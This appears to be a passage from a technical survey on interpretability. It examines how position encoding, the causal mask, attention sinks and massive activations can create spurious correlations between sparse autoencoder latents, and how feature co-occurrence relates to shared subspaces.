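The Llama 2 value of 0.14 may be a poor measure of the smooth curve. From layer 1 onwards, nearly all the energy of the model's position means lay in a single direction, and the relative norm stayed between 0.146 and 0.154 up to layer 11. We would expect this if a few extreme activations dominated both the position means and the full activations.

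### Learned and rotary encodings

The difference between GPT-2 and Llama 2 has a plausible cause in their design. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position is in the residual stream from the start. According to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), the Llama and Gemma models use *rotary encoding* instead. An attention head compares a *query*, a vector computed from the current token, with a *key* from each visible token. Rotary encoding first rotates both by angles proportional to their positions. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, with $R$ for the rotation, the score is

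$$\big(R(m)\,q\big)^\top \big(R(n)\,k\big) = q^\top R(n-m)\,k$$

The score depends on the distance between the tokens, not their positions in the sequence, and the encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. The vectors that a head copies and averages, its *values*, carry no position either. Yin, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *StableMask* that if every token in the input is identical, a head's output is the same at every position, because its weights sum to one and any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector. This holds even when the weights are unequal. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a rotary head departs from equal weights on constant input.

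Real text is not constant, so position can still get into the activations. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) reports an experiment with 64 repetitions of the same input. The queries were identical across repetitions before the rotation and different after it, and the differences between activations grew from layer to layer. (By Yin and colleagues' argument this could not happen with one token repeated throughout, so the input presumably contained something else as well.)

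Measurements on more recent rotary models concern attention more than activations. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B on Wikipedia excerpts of 256 tokens. They fitted each head's attention with one free parameter per distance between tokens, then measured how much more variance the two tokens' absolute positions explained. For queries among the first five tokens, the gain in explained variance was between 0.25 and 0.31 in the three models. It fell by a factor of about four over the next few tokens and was 0.003 beyond position 200.

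Removing the causal mask eliminated most of this dependence, leaving 35% in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. These percentages are rough because the models were not retrained to run without the mask. The result still suggests that the mask is a large source of position information in models whose position encoding is purely relative.

Position is harder to remove than to find, and deleting one position direction before computing co-variation may not eliminate the confound. In Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio and colleagues projected out the single direction that best predicted a token's position. This reduced dependence on absolute position by only 3%, whereas switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%.

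### Latents that follow position

SAEs for models with rotary encoding also have latents that track position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model. They focused on *dense* latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. For each one, they projected the activations from 5,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens onto its decoder direction. They then computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the sequence. They counted a latent as a position latent if $|\rho|$ exceeded 0.4.

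Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole sequence occurred throughout the model. Sentence and paragraph boundaries only approximate what the first group tracks. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph structure. Sentence latents were also hard to distinguish from paragraph latents because paragraph breaks usually follow full stops.

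Two latents that follow the same position variable are correlated even if nothing else connects them. If each is linearly related to position, with correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$, and they are otherwise independent, their correlation with each other is $r_1 r_2$. This is about 0.16 when both correlations with position are just above the threshold of 0.4, and 0.64 when both are 0.8.

Sentence position also escapes the usual correction. Sentences start at different token positions in different texts, so averaging over sequences at a fixed position blurs them out. Subtracting position means therefore leaves a sentence counter almost intact, and subtracting context means doesn't remove it either. The counter ends up in the residual part, where one would hope to find the coordinates of a concept moving together. It can be fairly slow as well. A signal that rises evenly over $n$ tokens and then starts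 again has

$$\Delta = \frac{12}{n+1}$$

which is 0.57 for sentences of 20 tokens and 0.12 for paragraphs of 100. The second value is close to that of a drifting signal with a correlation time of 17 tokens.

Most of the densest latents came in *antipodal pairs*, whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it takes two latents to cover both halves of a line. For a position variable, one might be active early and the other late. Grouping by co-activation would tend to separate such a pair. If each latent is active on 30% of tokens and the two are never active on the same token, $\phi = -0.43$, although both encode one variable. A method that compares timescales, or fits subspaces to decoder directions, could group them together.

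Sun and colleagues found another class of slow latents, in the middle layers, whose activity is not explained by position. These *context-binding latents* stay active over long stretches of text, and which latent in an antipodal pair is active often changes with the subject. What they respond to depends on the text. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

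To test whether these latents affect the model's output, the researchers had Gemma continue texts of at least 400 tokens, once normally and once steered towards each latent in a pair. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to passages from the same text where the first latent had been active, to passages where the second had been active, or to neither. When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction more than 75% of the time for the pairs the researchers classed as context-binding. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2 to 5% of continuations unclear. This rose to between 53 and 80% when the example passages came from other texts.

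Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other passages from that text more than it resembles anything about healthcare. Sun and colleagues also concede that the latents might encode some general property that is hard to put into words. But if their context-binding interpretation is right, how long one of these latents stays active is a poor guide to its meaning. A context-binding latent can stay active for a hundred tokens alongside an ordinary casino latent, then stand for something else in the next document. Such chance correlations should average out over a large corpus, but may not over a small or uniform one.

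### What averaging over earlier tokens does

The causal mask can produce slow, co-varying signals even without a position encoding. Take a feature whose values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ on successive tokens are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. If a head attends equally to all visible tokens, its output at position $t$ is the running mean

$$m_t = \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t} v_k$$

The variance of a mean of $t$ independent values is $1/t$. For an earlier position $s < t$, the two running means have the first $s$ values in common, each with weight $1/s$ in one and $1/t$ in the other. Hence

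$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_s, m_t) = s\cdot\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{t} = \frac1t, \qquad \mathrm{Corr}(m_s,m_t) = \frac{1/t}{\sqrt{1/(st)}} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}$$

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the positions, so it is 0.71 both between tokens 50 and 100 and between tokens 500 and 1,000. Lubana and colleagues found that similarity at a given lag changes with position, as this formula would suggest.

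Averaging alone makes the signal much slower. The input values are independent from one token to the next and have $\Delta = 2$. For the running mean, pooled over positions 1 to $T$, the mean squared change is $1/T$ and the variance is $H_T/T$, where $H_T = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T$. Dividing the first by the second gives $\Delta = 1/H_T$, which is 0.19 for 100 tokens. Most of the change happens at the beginning, so $\Delta$ is only 0.036 over positions 11 to 100.

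Now suppose the head averages two independent Gaussian features, giving $a_t$ and $b_t$. Their plain correlation is zero, because they are independent at every position. Their energies are another matter. Both variances fall as $1/t$, so both energies are large near the start of the sequence and small later on. At position $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t^2] = \frac1t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[a_t^2 b_t^2] = \frac{1}{t^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[a_t^4] = \frac{3}{t^2}$$

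Write $M_1$ for the average of $1/t$ over the positions in use and $M_2$ for the average of $1/t^2$. The energy correlation is then

$$\frac{M_2 - M_1^2}{3M_2 - M_1^2}$$

| Positions in use | Energy correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.29 |
| 11 to 100 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.15 |

These values are close to the 1/3 that a rare but genuine subspace feature, such as the weekday plane, would produce, so the two could be confused. Dropping the first ten tokens halves the effect in a sequence of 100 tokens but hardly reduces it in one of 1,000, because the effect depends on the ratio between the last position and the first one kept. Dividing each signal by its standard deviation at that position, estimated over many sequences, is safer. For two independent features, this makes the energy correlation exactly zero.

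The plain correlation of SAE latents is vulnerable too, because latents cannot be negative. Suppose two latents equal $a_t$ and $b_t$ when those values are positive, and are zero otherwise. Their average activation falls as $1/\sqrt t$, and their plain correlation over positions 1 to 100 is 0.13. A transformer's feed-forward layers can have a similar effect, because their non-linear functions can turn a position-dependent variance into a position-dependent mean.

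Real texts also have topics, and averaging connects topic with position. Suppose 5% of a feature's variance on each token comes from a component that stays constant through the document. This component makes up 5% of the variance of the running mean at the first token, half at token 19, and 84% at token 100, because the fluctuations around it average out. A head that attends broadly therefore forms an estimate of the document's topic that becomes more reliable later in the text. Two latents that read this estimate will share both its dependence on topic and its gradual strengthening, so subtracting a mean for each topic and a mean for each position cannot completely separate the two effects.

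### Models without position encodings

Experiments on models without position encodings confirm that the causal mask alone provides position information. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained with no position encoding, learned position vectors, fixed sinusoids or ALiBi, the distance penalty that BLOOM uses. On the Pile, the largest model without an encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10 (lower is better), compared with 13.05 for learned vectors and 12.51 for ALiBi.

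They then trained small networks to predict a token's position from its activation at each layer. For the model without an encoding, the predictions started no better than chance, improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network were about as accurate as those for the model with learned vectors. All the models lost position information in the final layers, which fits the late decline of the position means in GPT-2.

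The predictions were sharper near the start of a sequence than further along. The running mean has the same property. If $d$ independent features have variance $1/t$ each, a reader can estimate $t$ from the length of the vector, with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/d}$. For the 2,048 dimensions of the largest model this is 3%, or 3 tokens at position 100 and about 30 at position 1,000. (Trained models may well use a different method, but any method based on averaging over the preceding tokens faces a similar loss of resolution.)

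As a control, Haviv and colleagues trained masked language models, which fill in missing words and can attend in both directions. These models failed without positional encodings, reaching a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with them. The researchers conjecture that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, also studied untrained models. They used small transformers without positional encodings on artificial tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers or reversing a string of digits. Their *adjacency score* compares a token's activation with those of pairs of earlier tokens, and measures how often the nearer token in the pair has the more similar activation. Random activations score about 0.5.

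| Model | Token embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Trained | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.76–0.85 |

The ranges cover four tasks. One layer of causal attention with random weights was enough to make neighbouring activations similar. The pattern did not appear in models without a causal mask.

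The formula for the running mean predicts this result. When many features are averaged in the same way, the cosine similarity between the activations at positions $s$ and $t$ is close to $\sqrt{s/t}$, which increases as $s$ approaches $t$. The formula applies when the random weights are small, because attention scores are then near zero and all tokens receive nearly equal attention. The pattern should fail when the weights are large enough to make attention pick out a few tokens. When Zuo and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.02 to 0.2, the score after the first layer fell from 0.97 to 0.55.

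The untrained models are the most worrying part of this evidence for anyone grouping features by slowness or persistence. They have learned nothing, so their smooth signals cannot reflect concepts. Subtracting position means would not help much either. In the untrained models, a probe could estimate position from how similar a token's activation was to the last one, but it did poorly when it had to read position from the activation itself. The similarity pattern exists in every sequence, but the directions that carry it depend on the sequence's tokens, so they cancel in an average over sequences.

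Training weakens the pattern but does not eliminate it. Zuo and colleagues suggest that early layers keep position information and later layers drop it in favour of information the task requires. The adjacency scores come from inputs of at most 22 tokens, so they may not apply to long texts.

The causal mask also provides less complete information about position than a position encoding does. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment with training data in which position mattered at both ends of the sequence. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour both ends, but a model with only the causal mask learned to favour the beginning and not the end.

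### From equal weights to learned attention

Trained heads rarely attend equally to everything, so the formulas above need adjusting. Let $w_{t,k}$ be the weight that position $t$ gives to token $k$. As long as the values are independent of one another and of the weights,

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_t) = \sum_k w_{t,k}^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(m_s, m_t) = \sum_k w_{s,k}\,w_{t,k}$$

The reciprocal of the variance can be interpreted as an effective number of attended tokens. Energies decline along the sequence only while this number grows. Neighbouring outputs are similar only if their attention weights overlap.

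| Attention pattern | Variance at position $t$ | Energy correlation, positions 1–100 | Energy correlation, positions 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all visible tokens | $1/t$ | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Equal weight on the last ten tokens | $1/t$, then constant at $1/10$ | 0.17 | 0 |
| All weight on the current token | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a head with a short window, discarding the first few tokens solves the problem, although the head's output still changes slowly from token to token ($\Delta = 0.2$ for a window of ten, once the window is full). Ruscio and colleagues argue similarly that if a rotary head's attention scores depend only on distance and fall off quickly enough, the sum that normalises its weights soon approaches a limit, and the effect of absolute position fades. This agrees with their finding that absolute position matters mostly in the first 25 tokens. Heads that attend broadly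 over hundreds of tokens stay closer to the first row of the table.

The argument about missing encodings applies directly to parts of some current models. *Position Encoding in Transformers* lists a configuration of GLM-5, a large open model, in which 64 dimensions of each query and key use rotary encoding and 192 use none.

The residual stream dilutes the effect because it also contains the current token's embedding and the outputs of all other heads and layers. Suppose each of the two directions carries an independent signal from the current token in addition to the running mean. If that signal has variance 0.1, the energy correlation over positions 1 to 100 falls from 0.29 to 0.16. If it has variance 1, the same as a single value, the correlation falls to 0.006. The large correlations in the table should therefore appear mainly along directions that broad averaging dominates, and a method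 that selects slowly varying signals will tend to select those directions.

Training also breaks the assumption that attention weights and values are independent. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced each head's attention with its average over a corpus, which depends on which token attends to which but not on the rest of the context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged. The original and averaged models diverged at about the stage when the models learned to continue repeated patterns from the context, and the gap widened as attention became correlated with the values it moved. Fixed averaging therefore describes a model well early in training but less well by the end, although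 the fixed weights in this study were not equal.

In trained models, tokens that attend to overlapping context will still have similar activations, whether or not that context contains anything persistent. Energies will also change along the sequence wherever the effective number of attended tokens changes. The specific values $\sqrt{s/t}$ and 0.29 do not apply to trained models.

Learned attention also adds a source of co-variation that equal weights don't have. The effective number of attended tokens can change from one token to the next, for example when a head copies a single earlier token at some positions and spreads its attention thinly at the rest. Everything the head writes is then strong or weak together. If the head copies on only a few tokens and its output is close to zero otherwise, it acts as a shared switch, and two independent Gaussian features that pass through it have an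 energy correlation of about 1/3. Correcting for position does not remove this correlation, because the switching depends on the text.

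## Attention sinks and massive activations

A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that copies an earlier token at a few positions must still put its attention somewhere at every other position. In most language models, much of it goes to the first token, whatever word that is, and a token that draws attention this way is called an *attention sink*. It usually also holds *massive activations*, values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream. Because these values occur in the same dimensions on the same tokens, any two signals that pick up part of them will rise together.

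### From a huge value to a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models, in which each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block:

1. One or two early blocks write huge values into a few dimensions of a few tokens.
2. The next blocks add values to these dimensions that are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the huge values persist through the middle layers.
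3. Before each attention block, normalisation divides every activation by its length. In a massive token, a few dimensions account for nearly all of the length, so everything else shrinks to almost nothing. Different massive tokens become nearly the same vector.
4. This vector gives each head a nearly constant key. In heads whose queries lie closer to this key than to the others, the token becomes a sink.
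5. One or a few late blocks write the same values with the opposite sign and cancel them.

For an affected dimension $k$, the early feed-forward block computes approximately

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant, and $s$ is a direction that is almost the same for all affected dimensions. These dimensions all depend on the single number $s^\top\tilde h$, so they become huge together and in fixed proportions. Very few tokens align with $s$, but the first token does because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards $s$. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so at later positions.

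*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the onset of massive activations to one layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block already favours the first token, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it enormously. From there on, the token's activation has nearly the same direction in every text and in later layers, and attention sinks appear in the next layer. Qwen3-4B puts no special token at the start of a text, so a fixed start-token embedding can't explain this constancy. The onset may not be confined to one layer in every model, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two such blocks in neighbouring layers of Qwen2.5 7B.

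Full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations. In early layers, several heads attend from such a delimiter mostly to itself, so the model processes it much like a first token. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found that in one Mistral-7B example, the first full stop had massive activations and the first token did not. When they put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start, the BOS token had the massive activations and the full stop no longer did. When they inserted the BOS token after the full stop, both tokens had them. Where massive activations occur thus depends on the model, the punctuation and whether the researcher adds a BOS token.

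### What one token does to a correlation

Suppose two dimensions hold independent noise with variance 1, except that both take the value $M$ on a share $p$ of tokens. Each dimension then has variance $(1-p)(1+pM^2)$, and their covariance is $(1-p)\,pM^2$, so

$$r = \frac{pM^2}{1+pM^2}$$

With $M = 1{,}000$ and one massive token in 512, the correlation is 0.9995. If a filter removes most of these tokens but one token in 10,000 remains massive, the correlation is still 0.99.

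Squaring makes this much worse. The energy correlation is $p(M^2-1)^2/\big(2+p(M^2-1)^2\big)$, which falls to one half only when about one token in 500 billion is massive. On/off statistics are more robust because they ignore size. The last two rows of the table are for two latents that are both active on every massive token and activate independently on all other tokens.

| Statistic | One massive token in 512 | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
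|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Energy correlation | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| $\phi$, latents active on 0.1% of other tokens | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| $\phi$, latents active on 1% of other tokens | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Massive activations can make unrelated signals look connected, but they can also make persistent signals look fleeting when measured with order-based statistics. A signal that takes the value 1,000 on the first token of each sequence has $\Delta \approx 1$, even if it is constant from the second token on. Lagged persistence is similarly misleading. A latent that marks 5% of documents, with a projection of 5 on every token of those documents and 0 elsewhere, has an $R_j(\tau)$ of 1 within a document. If the latent is also active on the first token of every 512-token document, with a projection of 1,000, $R_j(\tau)$ drops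 to 0.07.

### Covariance, cosine similarity and clustering

These effects extend well beyond the affected dimensions. Let $w$ be the share of total variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most, and suppose the rest of the variance is equal in all other directions. In $d$ dimensions, a random unit direction has an average squared component of $1/d$ along PC1. For two directions with exactly this component and nothing else in common, the correlation between their projections works out to

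$$r = \pm w$$

Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) measured $w$ in the middle layers of ten models and found values of 70 to 99.9%. In real models, variance is not equal in all other directions, so $\pm w$ is only a rough guide. But it suggests that almost any two directions in such a layer will be strongly correlated, whether or not they relate to a common concept.

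Cosine similarity between tokens has the same problem. If two 4,096-dimensional activations both have the value 1,000 in the same two dimensions and independent unit-variance noise in the rest, their cosine similarity is 0.998. Delisle and Tan cite Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity of activations.

If a researcher clusters tokens with k-means, the algorithm will tend to split off the tokens with massive activations first, because they account for most of the squared distance. Clustering directions by the absolute correlation of their projections may put nearly all of them in one group.

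### How the problem reaches SAE latents

An SAE that trains on massive tokens has to reconstruct them. It can use one latent that points along PC1, or several that point only partly along it and cancel in other directions. With $v$ for the direction of PC1 and $u$ for a unit direction orthogonal to it,

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(v\cos\theta - u\sin\theta) = a\,v$$

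Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with up to 64 active latents per token. This limit does not penalise large activations, so both solutions are equally good if there are spare latents. They found the second in every model. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 such latents (about 1% of the total), which they call *tiles*. On massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had a squared cosine with PC1 of at least 0.01.

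Tiles are close to a worst case for grouping by co-activation. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B had 62 of them, active almost exclusively on the BOS token. Because they co-activate so strongly, a method based on co-activation should return them as a tight group. But when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, only 3% of these latents had a counterpart, compared with 47 to 63% of all latents in the five models with the worst problem, so the group would reflect an accident of training rather than a concept in the model.

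A training penalty on the sum of activations discourages tiles, because two tiles need a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$ to match the output of one aligned latent with activation $a$. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. However, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 also rose, from 65 to 1,307. A group of such latents could then recur in every run and still co-vary because of massive tokens.

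### Which tokens researchers leave out

Many SAE developers avoid the problem by excluding certain tokens from training. For *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. For a chat version of the model, they also excluded the fixed text before the user's message, because activations there are much larger.

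Newer collections differ in how they choose which tokens to exclude. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, mostly kept the earlier training method and mention no change to how tokens are excluded. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, filtered out activations with extremely large norms at any token. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a simpler rule that drops the first position of every sequence and keeps the other 2,047.

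Whether dropping the first position is enough depends on the model. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance with different tokens left out, on sequences of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
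| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

The two rows for Llama fit what Oh and colleagues saw in Mistral. With a BOS token, the massive activations are nearly all in one place and easy to remove. Without it, they also appear later in the text, so excluding the first position doesn't remove them all. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position helped little, but dropping special tokens helped a lot. Padding may have moved the BOS token away from the first position. If so, filtering by token type is safer than filtering by index.

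Excluding special tokens is not always enough either. Delisle and Tan evaluated *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for Gemma-3-1B without start, end and padding tokens. At layers 7 and 13, the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained was 2.1 to 2.2 times as high outside PC1 as overall, which is possible only if PC1 still held at least half of the variance. The ratio was only 1.02 for comparable SAEs in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B.

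Longer sequences dilute massive activations but do not get rid of them. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 88% of the variance with sequences of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with about 2,050. The ratio of PC1 variance to the rest was thus 7.1, 2.0 and 0.5, falling roughly fourfold each time the length rose fourfold, as expected if each sequence had a fixed number of massive tokens. Two studies of the same model can therefore report quite different correlations just because they used sequences of different lengths.

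A norm filter removes delimiters with massive activations as well as first tokens, but the threshold has to suit the layer. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, removing activations with norms more than 20 times the median took out 0.8% of them and lowered PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, the same threshold removed nothing, and PC1's share stayed at 75%. Lowering the threshold to ten times the median reduced that share to 8%.

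The same tokens must also be filtered out in both training and analysis. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 on filtered activations, and it reconstructed ordinary tokens slightly better than a standard SAE did. When they included the massive tokens in the evaluation, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance. Its latent activations on those tokens are practically meaningless, so including them when computing co-activation reintroduces the confound.

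Delisle and Tan kept all tokens but subtracted each activation's component along PC1 before training the SAE, then added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, they recommend excluding latents from the ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01, which removes 0.7–3.9% of the active dictionary. Either step could precede a grouping method, but it would also remove anything else the model represents along PC1.

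These steps change only the analysis. Removing massive activations from the model itself would severely degrade its predictions. In Llama-3-8B, Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights behind the five largest values inside the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. This affected 0.0005% of the model's parameters but raised average perplexity from 8.2 to 122.7.

### The sink's effect on other tokens

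Dropping a sink from the statistics does not remove its influence on the tokens that attend to it. If a head at position $t$ gives the sink a weight of $a_t$, its output is

$$y_t = a_t\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a_t)\,u_t$$

where $v_{\text{sink}}$ is the sink's value vector and $u_t$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Whenever $a_t$ changes, all directions that overlap with $v_{\text{sink}}$ change together. The factor $1-a_t$ also scales the rest of the head's output, so a sink that takes nearly all the attention except on a few tokens turns the head into a shared switch.

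Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found signs of the first effect. They computed the covariance between token positions in the attention output of a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The covariance's leading pattern across positions often matched how strongly each token attended to the sinks, far more closely than a random pattern would. The measurement included the sink tokens and covered only the attention output, so the effect on the residual stream may be weaker.

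### Models with fewer sinks or smaller spikes

Attention sinks and massive activations are not inevitable in a transformer. The usual *pre-norm* design normalises the input of each block but not its output, so nothing limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are.

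| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each dimension separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention channel, set by the current activation | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
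| Gate on each attention channel, same for all inputs | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks. Training only on late positions made the activations ten times larger but greatly reduced the number of sinks. The two phenomena usually occur together, but neither requires the other, and a model can lack either one with little or no increase in perplexity.

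Of these changes, only the input-dependent gate greatly reduced both attention sinks and massive activations. It multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the head can output almost nothing without attending to a sink. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such gates lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and they note that Qwen3-Next, a large production model, uses them. In their own experiment with Pythia-410M, gating reduced the largest activation from 320 to 67 and the average attention on the first token from 0.084 to 0.013.

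These are large improvements for the models, but smaller ones for anyone computing correlations. If ordinary values have variance 1 and one token in 512 is massive, a value of 92 in two dimensions still gives those dimensions a correlation of 0.94, and 67 gives 0.90. The value would have to be under about 7.5 to bring the correlation below 0.1. Neither experiment reports the variance of ordinary values in the affected dimensions, so the real correlations could be lower or higher.

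A gate can also replace the sink as a shared control on everything a head writes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single gate for each head worked almost as well as one for each channel, with a largest activation of 186 and a sink ratio of 6.4%. But a single gate multiplies the head's whole output by the same number, so unrelated features can still rise and fall together in a model without sinks.

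## Whether features that occur together share a subspace

Even after a researcher has removed every confound described so far, two latents may still often be active on the same tokens. They may be parts of one concept, or they may represent two things that tend to appear together in the world, such as smoke and fire. Grouping latents by co-occurrence can also miss some that share a subspace. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday lie in the same plane, but almost no token activates both.

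Here, a pair of coordinates shares a subspace if its joint distribution is irreducible. A larger group of latents must also fit into fewer dimensions than it has members.

### A ring compared with an unrelated pair

The two coordinates of the weekday ring belong together, so a good co-variation statistic should give them a high score. But if weekdays make up 1% of tokens, the energy correlation of the two coordinates is only $(1-2q)/(3-2q) \approx 0.33$, with $q=0.01$. The unrelated pair gated by topic scores 0.47, where each latent is active on half the tokens of a topic that covers 10% of the corpus. (Squaring does not change a signal that is always 0 or 1, so this pair's energy correlation equals its $\phi$.) Any threshold low enough to accept the ring therefore also accepts the unrelated pair.

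The table adds two more pairs. For $\phi$, a coordinate counts as on when it is nonzero, and no day lies exactly on an axis. The last column uses only weekday tokens, tokens on which the switch is on, or tokens in the topic, depending on the pair.

| Pair | Plain correlation | Energy correlation | $\phi$ | Energy correlation on relevant tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates of the weekday ring | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | −1 |
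| Two independent Gaussian signals behind a switch that is on for 1% of tokens | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Latents for two different days, with one latent for each day | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.17 |
| Two unrelated latents gated by topic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

No measure computed over all tokens distinguishes the ring from the two independent signals, and the day latents look unrelated. The last column distinguishes the cases, but a researcher must decide which tokens are relevant before computing it. Choosing those tokens is easy for weekdays but hard for a concept nobody has identified yet.

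### Why a model may keep co-occurring features apart

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. The network adds up one direction $w_j$ for each feature, scaled by the feature's value $x_j$, and then tries to read every value back:

$$\hat x_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

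The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum over the other features is called *interference*.

Consider two features with non-negative values, unit-length directions with cosine similarity $c$, and no bias. If they are never active together, then when only feature $j$ is active, the output for feature $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,x_j)$. This is correctly zero for any $c\le0$, so they can point in opposite directions and share a single dimension without error. If they are always active together, the output for feature $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+c\,x_j)$, which equals the correct value $x_i$ only if $c=0$. This explains why Huang and Hahn expect training to separate features that co-occur and let features that exclude each other share dimensions.

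Trained networks gave features that occur together orthogonal directions when they had enough dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that were always active together but had independent values. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the features in each pair took orthogonal directions. When the two features in a pair were never active together, they took opposite directions. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features that were active together, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to one another.

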